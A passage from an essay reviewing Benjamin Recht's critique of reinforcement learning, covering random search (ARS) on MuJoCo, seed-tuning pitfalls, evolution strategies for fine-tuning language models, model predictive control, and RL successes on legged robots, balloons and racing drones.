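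They had also tuned ARS separately for each task, on three random seeds, as was then common. When they ran the chosen settings on 100 new seeds, ARS succeeded about 70% of the time on every task except Walker2d, where it succeeded 20% of the time. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

The Walker2d result shows how misleading three seeds can be. If each run has a 20% chance of success, all three will succeed less than 1% of the time. Yet the three tuning runs reached the reward threshold after 24,000 episodes on average. Mania and colleagues had tried many settings and kept the ones that did best on those seeds.

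They make the same point about sample complexity with a simple optimization problem. If a researcher fixes the random seed and tries about $1/\epsilon$ step sizes, one of them will land within $\epsilon$ of the answer in a single step. A paper that reports only this run will make the method appear to need only one sample, but a fair count would include the samples spent on tuning. The same issue affects the third step of their own method, discarding poor perturbations, which cut the episodes needed on Walker2d from 89,600 to 24,000 but added another parameter to tune.

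### Was the benchmark easy?

In the ninth part of his blog series, Recht concluded that "these MuJoCo demos are easy" and that conferences should stop using performance on them to decide which papers to accept. MuJoCo smooths the contact between foot and ground so that it can run fast, but that contact is much of what makes walking hard. Recht thought even the best simulated humanoid had a goofy gait that might not work on a real robot.

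On his blog, Recht says that random search does not break down on harder problems. In the survey, he asks whether it works less well on them and answers "yes", but this looks like a slip because he then describes the same successful results.

NIPS 2018 (now NeurIPS) published three reviews of the paper by Mania and colleagues. One reviewer called it an excellent contribution and said that the test on 100 seeds was the largest they had seen on MuJoCo. Another wanted comparisons with two more methods but was satisfied by the reply. The third remained unconvinced. This reviewer argued that the tasks would be easy if plain random search had nearly matched RL, but that Mania and colleagues had customized their algorithm, and customized algorithms generally do well on the problems they are made for.

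The results address part of this objection. With only the division by $\sigma_R$, random search reached the reward thresholds on five of the six tasks, which is strong evidence that the tasks don't require neural networks. But this version took 89,493 episodes on Hopper, compared with 10,000 for TRPO and 1,973 for the full ARS, so the claim that random search matches the best methods in sample efficiency depends on the other additions.

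The experiment is also weak evidence for Recht's broader argument for using models, because ARS and the methods it was compared with were all model-free. Recht points out in the survey that other researchers had designed these locomotion tasks to test model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller uses a model to plan a short way ahead, takes one step and plans again. According to Recht, MPC kept the humanoid upright even with a poor model, and its gaits looked considerably better than those from popular RL methods. That comparison favours models, but it is based on how the gaits look and does not measure how much data is needed to learn the model.

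The ranking from LQR also did not fully carry over. Plain policy gradient did far worse than random search on the double integrator, but PPO, a more refined policy gradient method, beat ARS on Walker2d at a million steps. Recht's Linearization Principle may still be right about plain policy gradient, but the refinements evidently affect performance.

### When searching parameters works

*Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) offers an explanation for ARS's success. A method that perturbs actions uses information about how the policy's parameters affect its actions, so it only has to find which actions are better. Perturbing the parameters instead ignores this information, but avoids having to work out which of a thousand actions earned the reward.

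They proved upper bounds on the number of samples each approach needs to reach a point where the squared slope of the objective is at most $\epsilon$:

$$\text{parameters: } O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\epsilon^3}\right),\qquad \text{actions: } O\!\left(\frac{p^2H^4}{\epsilon^4}\right).$$

In these formulas $d$ is the number of policy parameters, $p$ the number of entries in an action, and $H$ the number of steps in a run. Doubling the length of a run multiplies the bound for actions by 16 and leaves the bound for parameters unchanged, as long as the total cost of a run stays below a fixed limit. These too are upper bounds, so they only suggest a ranking.

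In an earlier short paper, *Exploration in Action Space*, Vemula and colleagues gave Walker2d as an example. Each action has six entries and each run lasts 1000 steps, so a method that perturbs actions searches 6000 dimensions. They said the parameter space has 17 dimensions, the size of the state. A linear policy with 17 inputs and six outputs actually has 102 parameters, which is still far fewer than 6000.

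Their experiments mostly fit this account. Policy gradient beat ARS at recognizing handwritten digits, a one-step task, with a network of 21,840 parameters. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah with linear policies, perturbing actions worked better for short runs and ARS worked better for longer ones, up to the 200 steps they tested. On an LQR problem with 100 state entries and a single action entry, they expected ARS to pull ahead once runs were longer than 100 steps, but it did so only at 160.

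On this account, the MuJoCo results are limited evidence about RL in general. ARS had nearly ideal conditions, with small linear policies and long runs. It should perform poorly on a large neural network. If the bound for parameters were tight, going from 102 parameters to seven billion would multiply the data requirement by nearly five quadrillion.

### Random search on language models

Training language models with billions of parameters has since tested that prediction. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often fine-tune it with RL, rewarding it for correct answers. Each token, a word or piece of a word, is an action, and the reward usually comes only at the end of the answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common policy gradient method, samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely.

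Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used random search instead, perturbing every weight in the model. They cite Vemula and colleagues for the view that this should be very inefficient. Each update tries 30 perturbed copies of the model, rescales their rewards to a standard deviation of 1, much as ARS does, and moves the weights towards the copies that scored well. They tested the method on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Random search raised a Qwen model with three billion parameters from 10.0% to 60.5% correct, while GRPO reached 32.5% at best. It beat RL on all seven models, and in most cases matched it with less than a fifth of the data.

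Qiu and colleagues' comparison did not hold up well when Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same random search code against a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, which covered two small models and four tasks. Abdi and colleagues describe the gaps as 3 to 4 percentage points, but on Countdown with a Llama model, GRPO scored 37.6% and random search 15.2%.

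Two models appear in both studies, which makes it possible to see what changed on Countdown:

| Model | Study | Random search | GRPO (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

Most of the difference comes from GRPO, whose scores rose by 42 and 23 points. Qiu and colleagues had tuned GRPO separately for each model, so the most likely explanation is a poor implementation or a poor range of settings. Recht had complained that RL researchers compared complicated methods with weak baselines, but here a weak baseline may have made the simple method look better.

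Random search still did far better than the bound on parameters would suggest. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that it beat GRPO on all four of their tasks with a four-billion-parameter model after 300 updates, for example by 74.0% to 68.8% on mathematics. They also offer a reason why so many parameters do little harm. Most directions in the space of weights hardly affect the task, and in those directions the updates add up to a random walk, whose expected squared length is

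$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2\approx\frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N}$$

after $T$ updates with $N$ perturbed copies each. With their step size of 0.00075, four billion parameters, 100 updates and 30 copies, the formula gives a length of about 87. They measured 87.28. Almost all of the movement, in other words, was noise that made no difference to the task. The number of directions that matter may be small, and the bound that Vemula and colleagues proved counts every parameter.

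The noise can still damage other abilities. After Hoy and colleagues trained the model on four tasks in turn, with 100 updates each, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%. With GRPO, which moved the weights about a hundredth as far, the score rose to 78.3%. Abdi and colleagues saw performance on an older task keep falling after progress on the new one had stopped. But *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that random search leaves a model with a wider range of solutions. Given several attempts at a problem, such a model is more likely than a GRPO-trained one to get at least one right, though GRPO is strong on single attempts.

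Other researchers have made the method more efficient. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) build each perturbation from two thin matrices instead of one full matrix. This speeds up training a hundredfold when models have billions of parameters and many copies are used. They report results competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) also stop trying each perturbation in both directions. With equal training time and models of up to 14 billion parameters, this improved results in eleven of fourteen settings and made none significantly worse.

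In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) also removed the updates. They randomly perturbed the trained weights up to 5000 times, kept the 50 copies that scored best on some training questions, and chose each answer by a vote among those copies. With the same training computation, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and Evolution Strategies on models of up to eight billion parameters, but answering a question takes 50 times as much computation. Part of the gain came from better answer formatting rather than better reasoning.

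Gan and Isola recall that in 2001 Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio found that random guessing solved some benchmarks of the day, and concluded that the benchmarks were too easy. Recht drew the same conclusion about the MuJoCo tasks from ARS. Gan and Isola have a different explanation for language models: training on varied text leaves the weights surrounded by good solutions to many tasks, and these solutions are denser in larger models. They found that small models have few such solutions nearby, so a careful search still matters for them. A crude method may therefore succeed as much because of its starting point as because the task is easy. This explanation doesn't apply to ARS, which started from a matrix of zeros, so Recht's conclusion about the MuJoCo tasks still holds.

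Recht's warning about seeds applies to the newer work too. Hoy and colleagues measured how much training on one task changed a model's answers on the other tasks, relative to the change on the trained task. The ratio averaged 0.53 for random search and 0.23 for GRPO, but the standard deviation for random search was 0.41, and they used three seeds.

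## How the argument spread and what physical machines have shown

Others had complained about random seeds before Recht. Peter Henderson, Riashat Islam and colleagues had shown in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) that deep RL results could change with the seed, the settings or the implementation, and Mania and colleagues credit them for this. According to Abel, Recht quoted OpenAI's own warning in Stockholm that RL results are tricky to reproduce. In February 2018, Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, had published a widely read essay, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. One of his examples was a leading Atari method that needed about 83 hours of play to match a typical human on games people learn in minutes.

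The idea that RL and control are one subject is older still. Richard Sutton, Andrew Barto and Ronald Williams published *Reinforcement Learning Is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* in 1992. Recht remarks on his 2019 slides that all the ideas in deep RL had been around since "NDP", meaning *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, a 1996 book by the control theorists Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis. Recht himself mostly contributed a way of testing methods, using a linear problem with a known answer and a baseline that needs little enough computation to run a hundred times.

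### Who took it up

The Linearization Principle came up in another tutorial on the same day. Abel records that Sanjeev Arora, speaking on the theory of deep learning, advised finding out what linear methods can do before committing to a deep model, and mentioned linear policies that beat deep RL on simple tasks. Abel called both tutorials excellent, and concluded from Recht's that RL and control theory "have loads in common" and that the two communities should talk more. This part of Recht's argument is less contentious because it doesn't require anyone to give up model-free methods.

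Learning for Dynamics and Control (L4DC), the conference on the overlap between the fields, first met at MIT in 2019. Recht organized it with Ali Jadbabaie, Pablo Parrilo, George Pappas and Melanie Zeilinger. In opening remarks quoted in MIT News' *IDSS hosts inaugural Learning for Dynamics and Control conference*, he said that researchers from the different communities had "all converged on a very similar set of research problems". The organizers invited RL researchers such as Sergey Levine and Emma Brunskill alongside control theorists such as Manfred Morari and Tsitsiklis. The second meeting took place online, and AIhub (2020) lists talks on how much data it takes to identify a system or to estimate a state that the learner cannot observe directly.

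Control theorists also held a tutorial session on RL in 2019. In *Control Theory for Reinforcement Learning*, Rantzer told the audience that he wanted to present ideas that could enrich control theory itself, rather than explain how to use machine learning for control. His introduction doesn't mention Recht, but two of the four speakers, Nikolai Matni and Stephen Tu, had developed Coarse-ID control with Recht.

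Elad Hazan and Karan Singh acknowledged Recht's tutorial more directly in their ICML 2021 tutorial, *Online and Non-stochastic Control*, where a slide summed it up as "Control ≈ RL". Recht's LQR problems have random disturbances, but Hazan and Singh allow any disturbances, even ones chosen by an adversary, and ask the learner to do nearly as well as the best policy in hindsight from some class. In the server room, this would cover bursts of computing that follow no fixed distribution. Their policies add a weighted sum of recent disturbances to the usual linear rule. If the learner knows $A$ and $B$, it can calculate each disturbance as $x_{t+1}-Ax_t-Bu_t$. The cost is convex in the weights, so gradient descent cannot get stuck, whereas the cost of an LQR policy is not convex in the matrix $K$.

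Recht also included the argument in a general machine learning textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2022), which he wrote with Moritz Hardt. The book covers dynamic programming and control before RL and argues that certainty equivalence is often the best approach.

The later literature is less clearly indebted to him. Vernade and colleagues cover much of the same ground as the tutorial in their 2026 paper, but cite neither it nor the survey, only the LQR paper by Dean, Mania and colleagues. This suggests that Recht's theorems about LQR are easier to trace in later work than his tutorial is. Vernade and colleagues attribute the convergence of control and RL to better data and computing. They also describe a cultural difference that Recht left out of his joke about departments with an "E". Control engineers expect a mathematical guarantee that a controller is stable, while RL researchers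 expect a good score on a benchmark.

### Planning with a model and learning the rest

According to Abel's notes, Recht ended the tutorial by proposing to use models, in particular model predictive control (MPC), which makes a new short plan after every step. Replanning makes a rough model tolerable. If the model predicts a car's position ten centimetres too far to the left, the next plan still starts from the car's actual position.

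A short plan has an obvious weakness, which is that the controller ignores whatever happens after the plan ends. Recht deals with this in the survey by adding an estimate of the later rewards. At each step, the controller solves

$$\text{maximize}\;\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^tR(x_t,u_t)+\gamma^N V(x_N)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,e_t),$$

where $V(x)=\max_u Q(x,u)$ is the most reward one can expect from state $x$ onward. With $N=1$, this is the choice that Q-learning makes, with a model supplying the next state. As $N$ grows, the estimate of $V$ matters less and the model matters more. For example, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a plan of 20 steps, an error in $V$ counts for only 36% of its size. Recht writes that it is not at all obvious which of the two a learner should try harder to get right.

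His example of learning both is a project by Ugo Rosolia, Ashwin Carvalho and Francesco Borrelli with radio-controlled model cars. Their controller plans a short stretch of track and must end each plan in a state that the car has already visited. It assigns that state the cost of finishing the lap from there last time. The car can therefore try a new line through a bend only if the line brings it back to a state from which it has already finished a lap. Every lap adds states, so later plans have more places to end. Recht reports that the car drove better than a human operator after a few laps.

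This is impressive compared with the millions of steps that RL methods used on simulated robots. However, the car needs at least one completed lap to start from, and it drives the same track every time. Recht also liked that the method lets engineers write limits on states and actions into the planning problem, and he saw it as a direct way to balance safety with performance. He suggested combining it with Coarse-ID control so that the plan would also allow for error in the model.

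MPC can be too slow for real-time control. The humanoid controller that Recht admired ran much slower than real time in 2012, and its designers used a cruder version at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government contest for rescue robots. A neural network does its heavy computation during training and then produces an action in milliseconds, which turned out to be a considerable advantage on fast-moving machines.

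### Walking robots, balloons and racing drones

In March 2018, Mania and colleagues wrote that nobody had successfully deployed model-free methods on physical systems "outside of research demos", a claim that was soon out of date. They blamed the lack of deployment on how much data the methods needed and how hard it was to choose among them and implement them.

Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich published *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* in January 2019. Their robot, ANYmal, has four legs and is about the size of a large dog. They trained a neural network policy in a rigid-body simulator with TRPO, one of the methods ARS had been compared with. The motors were hard to simulate, so they recorded the real ones for a few minutes and fitted a second network to predict the torque each command would produce. The policy then worked on the real robot without further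 training, and ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record. Policies trained with simpler motor models failed on the robot. In 2022, Takahiro Miki and colleagues reported that an ANYmal with a learned controller had completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people.

The first clear exception to "research demos" was probably a controller that Marc Bellemare and colleagues (2020) trained for Loon, a company that provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. A Loon balloon could steer only by rising or sinking into a wind that blew the right way. The learned controller outperformed the company's existing one in a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, and Loon used it at several locations around the world. Two years later, Jonas Degrave and colleagues used RL to control the magnetic coils that hold the plasma in an experimental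 fusion reactor.

*Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich, describes Swift, a system that flies a racing drone using only the sensors and computer on board. Swift raced three champion human pilots over three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. It lost four races after colliding with its opponent, four after hitting a gate and two because it was slower.

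Kaufmann and colleagues trained Swift's policy with PPO for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. At the 100 commands per second that Swift used in flight, a real drone would need more than eleven days of continuous flying to collect the same experience. They then flew the real drone, measured how its motion and its estimates of its own position differed from the simulation, added these differences to the simulator and trained for another 20 million steps. The policy chose the total thrust and rotation rates, as a human pilot does, and a conventional controller turned these into motor speeds.

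### When RL beat optimal control

Swift raced against people, whereas Yunlong Song and colleagues from the same laboratory compared RL with optimal control in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023). They ran both on the same kind of drone. They tested two optimal controllers, both using MPC. One followed a precomputed path that was the fastest possible according to the model, and the other could trade closeness to a path against progress along it. The RL policy had no path to follow and earned reward for progress towards the next gate.

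The RL policy flew faster and more reliably, reaching 108 kilometres per hour and accelerations of more than 12 times gravity after minutes of training. Because Recht had specifically recommended MPC, this result is the most direct challenge to the tutorial from a physical machine.

Song and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to a better objective rather than better optimization. Control engineers usually split racing into two problems, planning a path and then tracking it. The fastest path uses nearly all the thrust the motors have, so little is left for corrections when a gust or an unmodelled drag force pushes the drone off course. The tracking controller then steers the drone back toward the path, even if a different route to the gate would now be quicker. The RL policy doesn't have to follow a planned path. It had also trained on many variations of the simulated drone, a technique called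 domain randomization, so it had already encountered such errors.

The explanation limits what the result implies for MPC. The formula above does not require the controller to follow a path, so an engineer could in principle reward progress through the gates instead. But this objective is hard for MPC's solvers to handle, because they must finish in a few milliseconds and work best with smooth cost functions. RL only needs to observe the reward. Recht had presented this as a weakness, because methods that use only rewards waste information, but a fast simulator generates samples quickly, so the freedom to use any reward matters more there.

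### How model-free are these successes?

PPO and TRPO are model-free in the sense that they use only the simulator's outputs. But the engineers who built the simulator wrote down the physics of the machine, measured its parameters and fitted the remaining errors to data. The whole procedure is therefore what Recht called model-based, because it estimates the dynamics and then uses model-free RL to compute a policy from the estimate.

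Domain randomization likewise resembles Coarse-ID control. In the earlier example of a single heat source, the learner could only narrow $a$ to between 0.87 and 1.03. With domain randomization, it could simulate many sources with values from this range and pick the gain with the lowest average cost. Coarse-ID control would instead minimize the worst cost, with a guarantee. Without that guarantee, instability can go unnoticed in short simulations. With a gain of 0.02, a source with $a = 1.03$ still heats up by 1% a step, which is hard to notice in ten steps.

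The hardware results therefore support Recht's claim that models save data on real machines, but count against another claim in the survey, that machine learning seems better suited to fitting models than to "direct control". ANYmal and Swift each use a neural network to choose actions, and it does so better than the alternatives their designers had. In 2019, Recht still saw machine learning's uses in control as perception and forecasting for MPC, and his slides include the remark that most deep RL algorithms "don't really 'work'".

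Some robots have also learned without a simulator. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), Laura Smith, Ilya Kostrikov and Sergey Levine used a model-free method related to SAC to teach a small four-legged robot to walk in about 20 minutes, both outdoors and in the laboratory. The same year, Philipp Wu and colleagues reported in *DayDreamer* that a similar robot had learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour, using a model it learned as it went. The tasks and set-ups differ, so the two times don't show which approach is better. But a laboratory can easily run a robot for 20 minutes, so Mania and colleagues' objection about data no longer applies to simple walking.

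The label "model-free" is not clear-cut for SAC and related algorithms, which store past transitions and train on them repeatedly. Vernade and colleagues note that one can regard this store as a model of the dynamics, in which the learner looks up what happened instead of computing a prediction.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2025), a survey by Chen Tang and colleagues in an Annual Reviews journal, grades systems on a scale from simulation only to commercial products. Legged walking is among the most mature uses, while handling objects is much less mature, partly because contact with varied objects is hard to simulate. The survey calls for stable methods that can learn from little real-world data, which is close to what Recht asked for in 2018.

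Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robot learning to develop as language models did, with large-scale training on demonstrations followed by RL in simulation. In his view, the remaining research problem is to build simulations from real scenes, train in them and transfer the result to the real robot. If he is right, the next stage of robot learning will depend heavily on system identification, although the system to be identified will be an environment such as a kitchen or a warehouse rather than a matrix with nine entries.

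A policy trained in simulation may still perform poorly if the machine changes after training, a problem control engineers recognized decades ago. Vernade and colleagues demonstrated this on HalfCheetah, a MuJoCo task that SAC learned to run in about 200,000 steps. When they halved the damping in the joints, as lubrication might, the policy's performance fell sharply. They then had the policy choose target angles for the joints and added an adaptive controller, which adjusted its feedback so that the joints responded as they had before the change. With this controller, HalfCheetah ran well again. However, they had to modify the adaptive method to handle such a nonlinear body, which voided its usual stability guarantee, and they tested it only in simulation.

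### Recht on RL for language models

Recht's more recent work on RL concerns language models rather than physical machines. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, study training these models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Recht's earlier definition of RL as optimal control with unknown dynamics fits this problem poorly because the dynamics are known. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added.

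Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. Plain policy gradient increases $p$ by following $\nabla p$. Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and trains on the correct ones. On average this follows $\nabla p/p$, which is the gradient of $\log p$. GRPO subtracts the average reward for the question and divides by the standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a reward of 0 or 1. With many sampled answers it therefore follows

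$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

Davis and Recht conclude that these popular algorithms all perform gradient ascent on an increasing function of $p$. They differ in how much weight they give to questions of different difficulty:

| Chance of a correct answer | Policy gradient | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
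| 99% | 1 | 1 | 10 |

For a single question, all three have the same best outcome, $p=1$. Over many questions, a model that cannot get everything right will make different trade-offs depending on which one it is trained with. GRPO puts as much weight on questions the model almost always gets right as on those it almost always gets wrong, which few people would choose deliberately. The analysis is in the spirit of the tutorial because it replaces a collection of named algorithms with one optimization problem and shows what each algorithm maximizes. It does not show which will train the best model, because that also depends on gradient noise and on how progress on one question affects others.

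RL researchers are still arguing about the other half of Recht's complaint, the benchmarks. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, asks why the field still relies on variants of PPO after about a decade. He thinks better algorithms exist, but researchers have no agreed way to rank them from scores on the many available benchmarks, so knowledge does not accumulate. Researchers care only whether an improvement on a benchmark carries over to some other problem, which their papers usually don't name.

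Vinitsky's argument also applies to Recht's remedy, though he is not replying to Recht. A method that does well on LQR may still do badly on a walking robot or a language model.
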